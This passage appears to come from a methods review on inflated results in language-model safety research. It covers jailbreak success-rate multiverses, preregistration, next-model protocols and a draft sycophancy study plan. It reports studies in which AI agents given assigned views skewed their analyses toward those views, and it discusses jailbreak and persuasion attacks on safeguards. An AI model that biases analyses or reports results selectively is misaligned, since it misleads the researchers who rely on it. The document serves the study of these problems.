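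The objection applies strongly to jailbreak research. The average across Nguyen and colleagues' three judges, all eight attacks and three models is 38.4%, but it falls to 23.4% without the keyword rule. The lower figure is easier to defend because keyword rules performed badly against human raters in the StrongREJECT study. But it isn't a good estimate either, because the classifier's results for translation and DeepInception look wrong, and nobody has independently checked the Qwen3 judge. The remedy is to compare each judge with human labels and keep only the judges that are accurate enough. Poor settings in the grid distort Maple and colleagues' Variant Sensitivity Measure in a similar way.

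Other choices, such as the number of attempts or whether the judge measures willingness or usefulness, change the quantity being estimated, so averaging over them makes no sense. In the invented grid above, a researcher who wants the effect within ten attempts should use ten plain requests as the baseline and leave out the keyword rule. This reduces the 288 combinations to 24, and the variation among those 24 is a much better guide to the uncertainty about that effect.

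Researchers could also use this filtering to steer the result, by dropping the options that give unwelcome answers. Steegen et al. accept that the list of options is subjective, and Del Giudice and Gangestad ask researchers to publish the reasons for every exclusion. Even a well-justified multiverse can't reveal an error that all its options share, such as harmless requests in every test set.

### When AI agents run the analyses

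AI agents can now write the code for an analysis, run it and report the result, which makes a large multiverse much cheaper but also makes it easier to search for a preferred answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 real data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They assigned each agent one of two opposing views in its prompt but told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

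The agents' reported results leaned towards the views they were assigned. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views on the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. Reviewers usually didn't catch the problem from reading the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and in a sample of 40, most members of a three-person panel of human experts approved 31.

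In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three other questions. An agent told to look hard for supporting evidence was 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to support the hypothesis than one told that the hypothesis was implausible. An AI auditor rejected many of the worst analyses, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The two studies differ on whether a belief alone is enough to bias an agent. Bertran and colleagues found only modest differences when the prompt merely called the hypothesis plausible or implausible. The amount of searching may explain the disagreement, because Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 analyses, and the opposing groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged later.

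The same kind of search would be easy in jailbreak research, which neither team studied. An agent could apply dozens of judge prompts and scoring rules to one set of saved responses, then report the combination with the highest success rate.

Agents can also show where a reported result lies among the alternatives. Miao and colleagues propose an *m-value*:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

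Their agents produced 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed review, at a cost of about $100. If 50 of them gave a result at least as high as a published one, the published result's m-value would be 2 × 50/4,392, or about 0.02, which would mark it as unusual. Of the results that human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from choosing at random from the same set of analyses. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, so some results may look unusual only because the agents' analyses left those methods out.

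Readers can estimate how much hidden searching a result would survive even when nobody has recorded the search. Yang and Chen (2026) did this for rankings of language models in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They cite Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before a release and published the best. A lead of about 1.6 standard errors is significant if only one version was tested, but the best of 27 would need a lead of roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, depending on how similar the versions are. Of 394 claims that one model ranked above the next, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden search. Readers could use the same calculation to test a new attack's lead over an older one, if they assume a number of settings that the researchers might have tried.

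Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the exact prompts they give their agents and the full range of results. A complete log would reveal a search for a favorable result only if it covered every session. Otherwise, a researcher could run an agent ten times, delete nine of the logs and publish the one with the highest success rate.

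## Can preregistration work for experiments on language models?

In a preregistration, researchers write down their hypotheses, design and analysis before they collect data. They file the document with a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which time-stamps it, and readers can later compare the plan with the paper. A researcher who has already declared which run will count gains less by deleting the logs of the other runs.

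### What a plan can and can't prevent

Preregistration mainly limits researcher degrees of freedom. If the plan names one judge, one set of prompts and one attempt budget, the author can't quietly switch to whichever combination gives the highest success rate. But the author can still abandon a weak result, and a journal can still reject it. A registered report solves this problem because the journal accepts the study based on its plan. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes this as the main advantage of registered reports. It is probably also why registered reports in psychology confirm far fewer hypotheses than ordinary papers.

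Neither preregistration nor a registered report corrects systematic error. A plan can commit a team to a keyword judge or to a test set full of harmless requests, and either choice will make the measured success rate too high. Reviewers of a registered report can at least object before the experiment is run.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues registered their predictions before each experiment and published a list of the outcomes, including the failures. They built 150 small models with 1 billion parameters each, using 25 training datasets, three separate pretraining runs on each, and two versions of the later safety training that differed only in the order of the examples. They had predicted that the choice of dataset would affect which jailbreaks work at least as much as a new pretraining run does, but they found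 the reverse. Their plan did not cover everything, and they also listed 11 changes made after registration and 11 analyses chosen after seeing the data.

The plan didn't make the judge accurate. Two of the researchers checked responses by hand and found that only about 53% of those the judge had counted as compliant actually were. The main comparison between models still held with human labels, but a success rate based on the judge alone would have been far too high.

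Preregistration did not prevent an inflated result in one study. Chang and colleagues predicted that the ranking of two attacks with similar success rates would reverse at least twice as often between separately pretrained models as between models that shared a pretraining run. The registered analysis gave reversal rates of 58.5% and 18.6%, respectively, which clearly met the prediction. The researchers then noticed that their rule for selecting similar attacks necessarily raised the first figure. A rule chosen after seeing the data gave 43.4% and 29.3%, a ratio of 1.5, which is below the predicted minimum of 2. The unplanned analysis is more credible here, and readers can judge that because the paper reports both.

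### When the model has already answered

A researcher can privately send a language model thousands of queries, find the prompts that work, and then file a plan predicting a result they have already seen. The plan's time stamp would be genuine, but it wouldn't reveal what the researcher knew when they filed it. This is less of a problem in drug trials, because a company can't know how patients will respond before the trial has treated any.

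Reused datasets cause the same problem. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) imagine Hippocrates examining ten wounded soldiers, noticing which of his two hypotheses fits, and registering only that one.

Some researchers try to address this through disclosure. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of a model tuned for longevity research, registered a plan on OSF in November 2026, along with a digital fingerprint of the file and an account of what the team already knew. The fingerprint proves that nobody altered the plan afterwards, but it can't reveal queries that a team chose not to mention. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports registering ten hypotheses before scoring, but without time stamps from an outside registry, so readers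 must also trust its account of the order of events.

A stronger remedy is to make the result depend on something that doesn't exist when the researcher files the plan, such as a new set of items or a new model.

### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, developed the second option for researchers who use language models to label data. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, registers it, and runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The plan specifies the prompts, the sampling settings, how to parse answers and handle invalid ones, and the formula for the outcome. It also needs a rule for choosing the model that is precise enough for an outsider to tell whether any new release qualifies. The rule can include, for example, a price limit or a minimum benchmark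 score.

To test the idea, they needed tasks where they knew the claimed effect was absent. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Public chatbots didn't exist then, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories in each pair. A dishonest researcher could claim that a diet programme had begun between the two days, but none had, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

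The study tested 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some used leading prompts, such as one that described a diet programme as promising, and others changed only the sampling settings or the number of items per prompt. A result counted as manipulated if it passed a fixed threshold.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% |
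| Threshold for a manipulated result | 3% | 53% |
| Manipulated results among all valid ones | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Survived on the next model | 6 of 23 | 12 of 44 |
| Blocked (95% interval) | 73.9% (53.5–87.5%) | 72.7% (58.2–83.7%) |

The share of configurations blocked needs a baseline. Only 12% of all results on the peer reviews passed the threshold, so a configuration picked at random would fail on the next model about 88% of the time. Configurations that had already worked once failed 74% of the time, so the manipulation partly carried over to the next model.

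On the food diaries, 27% of the manipulated results survived, barely more than the 24% expected for any configuration, which suggests that many of them were luck. A model that guessed at random would reach the threshold of 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low to detect small shifts, and only two of the 44 results reached 59%, the level they give for statistical significance. The protocol should prevent the selection of lucky results, but a fresh set of diaries would have removed much of that luck without a new model.

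They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced manipulated results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and only one did so again on Grok 4.20. The proportion that did not, six out of seven, is encouraging but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 49% to 97%. Their plan hadn't listed GPT 5.4 among the earlier models because it was so new. Starting from GPT 5.3 instead gives five manipulated results, none of which recurred on Grok 4.20.

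Grok 4.20 passed the threshold in five of its 22 combinations of task and configuration. A researcher who waited for its release without committing to a plan could therefore have searched again and found a false result to report.

The protocol sacrifices little statistical power and adds only a short delay. When the team built real effects into the diary data, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited 14.5 days on average for an eligible model.

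An obvious way to cheat is to file several plans privately and publish only the one that works. If each manipulated configuration independently has a 27% chance of surviving, five plans give an 80% chance that at least one does. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and OSF makes every plan public after an embargo. These rules make cheating this way harder but not impossible.

### When the claim is about one model

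Those experiments used models to measure reviews and diaries, which stayed the same whichever model read them. A vulnerability study measures the model itself, so if an attack works on one model and fails on the next, the first result may have been inflated or the new model may be safer.

Two persuasion studies show the difficulty. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reported that classic persuasion techniques raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. The team later ran a more rigorous version, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), with 126,000 conversations on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The effects were markedly weaker, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*. Because both the method and the models changed, the weaker effects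 don't show whether 72.0% was too high for GPT-4o mini.

Even a model closely related to the original can be a poor substitute for it. Chang and colleagues compared the success of 91 attack templates across pairs of models. When the two models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the same template was the most successful on both in only 27% of pairs. When they shared a pretraining run, the figure was 67%. These were very small models, but the result suggests that failure to reproduce a finding on the next model should not be treated as a refutation.

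A claim about one model therefore has to be tested with new items on the same dated version of that model. The next-model protocol suits claims about language models in general. It could also be used to choose the judge model, which is a measuring instrument even in a jailbreak study. A team could save the target model's responses and register that the next eligible model will judge them, provided that model first passes a check against human labels.

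### The debate in language-processing research

When van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration for this field in 2021, they searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found only four papers that mentioned it. Two years later Søgaard and colleagues replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one in favour and one sceptical.

In the experience of van Miltenburg and colleagues, preregistering a plan adds little work, because researchers have to describe their methods for an ethics board or in the paper anyway. The sceptic answers that registered reports also take up reviewers' time, and that short forms tend to get longer. The amount of extra work probably depends on which practice a team adopts, since an unreviewed plan takes no reviewer time.

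The 2021 paper argues that a researcher whose plan a journal has accepted can work slowly without fear that a rival will publish first. The sceptic worries that people will rush out plans to claim a topic, discouraging others who might have studied the topic better. Søgaard and colleagues add that mistakes in this field do little harm because other teams quickly correct them. This argument is less convincing for commercial models, since providers withdraw them and many published experiments can't be rerun.

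The hardest question is how preregistration would affect exploratory work. The sceptic's example is a study of a multilingual model in which Pires and colleagues found patterns across languages and scripts that nobody could have listed in advance. Neither side wants to forbid such research, and van Miltenburg and colleagues ask only that authors label it as exploratory. But if preregistration becomes a mark of quality, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses. Much red teaming is exploratory in this sense, so researchers would probably find fewer vulnerabilities if the field rewarded only planned tests.

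One well-designed study can give a negative result about a rate. If a paper reports that an attack succeeds on 60% of requests of a certain kind, a study that finds 20%, with a narrow interval, contradicts it. The sceptic also doubts that preregistration would produce more negative results, but the argument for this applies only to claims that an effect exists. One successful setting is enough to show that a technique can help, while showing that it never helps would require testing every setting.

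As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory research where errors could do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal decision support. By that standard, a study that estimates how often a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice would need to be preregistered, but a search for new jailbreaks would not.

### Preregistered studies of distraction and deception

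Preregistered studies of vulnerabilities are still rare, but some appeared in 2026. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) includes a registered follow-up on distraction, in which a model had to keep a count over 200 steps. The researchers compared a block of relevant codes in the prompt with an otherwise identical block of irrelevant ones. The model failed to keep the count in 19 of 20 runs with either block, and in none of the runs without a block.

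Under the plan, the two failure rates would count as equivalent if their ratio lay between 0.8 and 1.25. The estimate was 0.91, but its 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 2.5, so the paper reports neither a difference nor equivalence. It also reports no support for its prediction that relevance would matter. Without the registered margin, an author could easily have presented 0.91 as proof that relevance makes no difference.

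*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) preregistered four of its five experiments on deception. The researchers settled the analysis rules for the other experiment after data collection had begun, and they warn readers not to treat it as confirmatory.

Evaluation institutes don't appear to publish comparable plans for individual tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) may come closest. For each attack, it tries a range of documented settings on development prompts and keeps those with the highest success rates. Some of those settings may have done best by chance, but that won't inflate the models' scores if the benchmark uses different prompts for scoring. It also reports failed attempts to reproduce the published success rates of some attacks.

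### A draft plan for a sycophancy study

The following plan is for a study of one model. The design borrows its control from Huang and Zhang.

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | How much more often does one dated model version abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it than when the user neutrally asks again? |
| Items | 800 factual questions with one correct answer each, drawn at random from a larger pool that an outside group writes after registration, in fixed proportions by subject |
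| First answer | One per question, at the provider's default settings; only correct answers enter the main analysis |
| Neutral control | The same conversation without the objection, ending in the same request for a final answer |
| Samples | For each correct first answer, one reply to each of four wordings of the objection, and four replies to the control |
| Judge validation | Two people who don't know the condition label 200 pilot replies with the objection and 200 without; the judge must agree with them on at least 98% of each group |
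| Main outcome | Net flip rate, averaged over questions, with a 95% interval from resampling questions |
| Smallest effect of interest | 5 percentage points |
| Stopping rule | Collect all replies before analysing any; if the provider withdraws the version, stop and report the incomplete data |
| Prior knowledge | All earlier queries to this model with similar prompts, and their results |

If the model gets about 80% of the questions right, 640 will enter the main analysis. If the objection and the control lead to different outcomes on 20% of those, detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power takes 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 628 questions with a single reply per condition. The four replies make the estimate somewhat more precise.

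The full study would collect about 5,900 responses, but *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) rightly advises researchers to base the sample size on independent units, which here are the questions. It also recommends deciding in advance which tests will share a correction for multiple comparisons. This plan has only one main test, and everything else, such as how often objections correct wrong answers, is secondary.

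The interval would extend about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. If it lies entirely above 5 points, the team reports an effect large enough to matter. If it lies entirely below 5, the team reports that any effect is too small to matter. If it includes 5, the result is inconclusive.

The plan uses four wordings because a single one can have an unusual effect. Huang and Zhang found that two versions of the same mild objection differed by 20 points in their effect on Claude Sonnet 5. The 98% requirement is strict because a judge that wrongly marked 2% of the answers as changed in one condition and missed 2% in the other would already shift the result by 4 points.

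Human labels can show whether an answer changed, but not whether a user would find the change sycophantic. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise the field for not studying human perception. A team that wants to make claims about flattery would need to ask raters separately whether they find the change sycophantic.

### From open-ended search to a confirmatory test

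Although researchers cannot preregister the discovery of an attack that nobody has thought of, they can search freely for attacks on one set of requests and preregister a test on another. Machine learning already has a similar rule, which is to tune a model on one part of the data and test it once on a held-out part.

In practice people find the rule hard to follow. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, proposed registering a plan twice, before training a model and again before testing it, and watched six doctoral students try this on a survey about depression. All but one saw clear value in it. But when the researchers asked what the students would do if the test result was disappointing, three described going back to the test data. Unless they reported doing so, their final accuracy would have been misleadingly high.

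The search for a jailbreak can involve any number of prompts, settings and judges. The team should keep a log of them, and *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) recommends documenting how prompts change. When the search ends, the team registers the final attack, the model version, the attempt budget, the judge and a baseline with the same number of plain requests. It then runs the attack once on fresh requests. If the attack rewrites its prompt for every request, the plan should specify the rewriting procedure and its limits, since the final prompts don't exist yet. Nguyen and colleagues also advise separating the evaluation that guides an attack from the one that reports its success, because an attack optimized against a judge can end up exploiting that judge's mistakes.

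Suppose the best attack succeeds on 70% of 100 requests during the search and on 55% of 400 new ones. The rate to publish is 55%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 60%. If the two sets are equally hard, the 15-point gap is an estimate of how much the search inflated the first figure. The successes from the search are still evidence that the attack can work, and that claim needs no preregistration.

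Huang and Zhang did something similar for sycophancy. They chose their main tests after a first analysis of the data, then ran a confirmation round with a fixed sample size and one main comparison for each question. In the first analysis, models ranked differently under stated opinions than under bare challenges. The average rank correlation was 0.86 higher within each kind of pressure than between the two kinds. On 80 fresh items with reworded prompts, this gap was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.78. The pattern held but was weaker, either because selection had exaggerated it or because the wording had changed.

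A team can register an attack and keep the plan private until the developer has had time to respond. The registry's time stamp will still show that the plan came before the test. However, the team should run the test before telling the developer, because a patch released before the test would lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to inflation.
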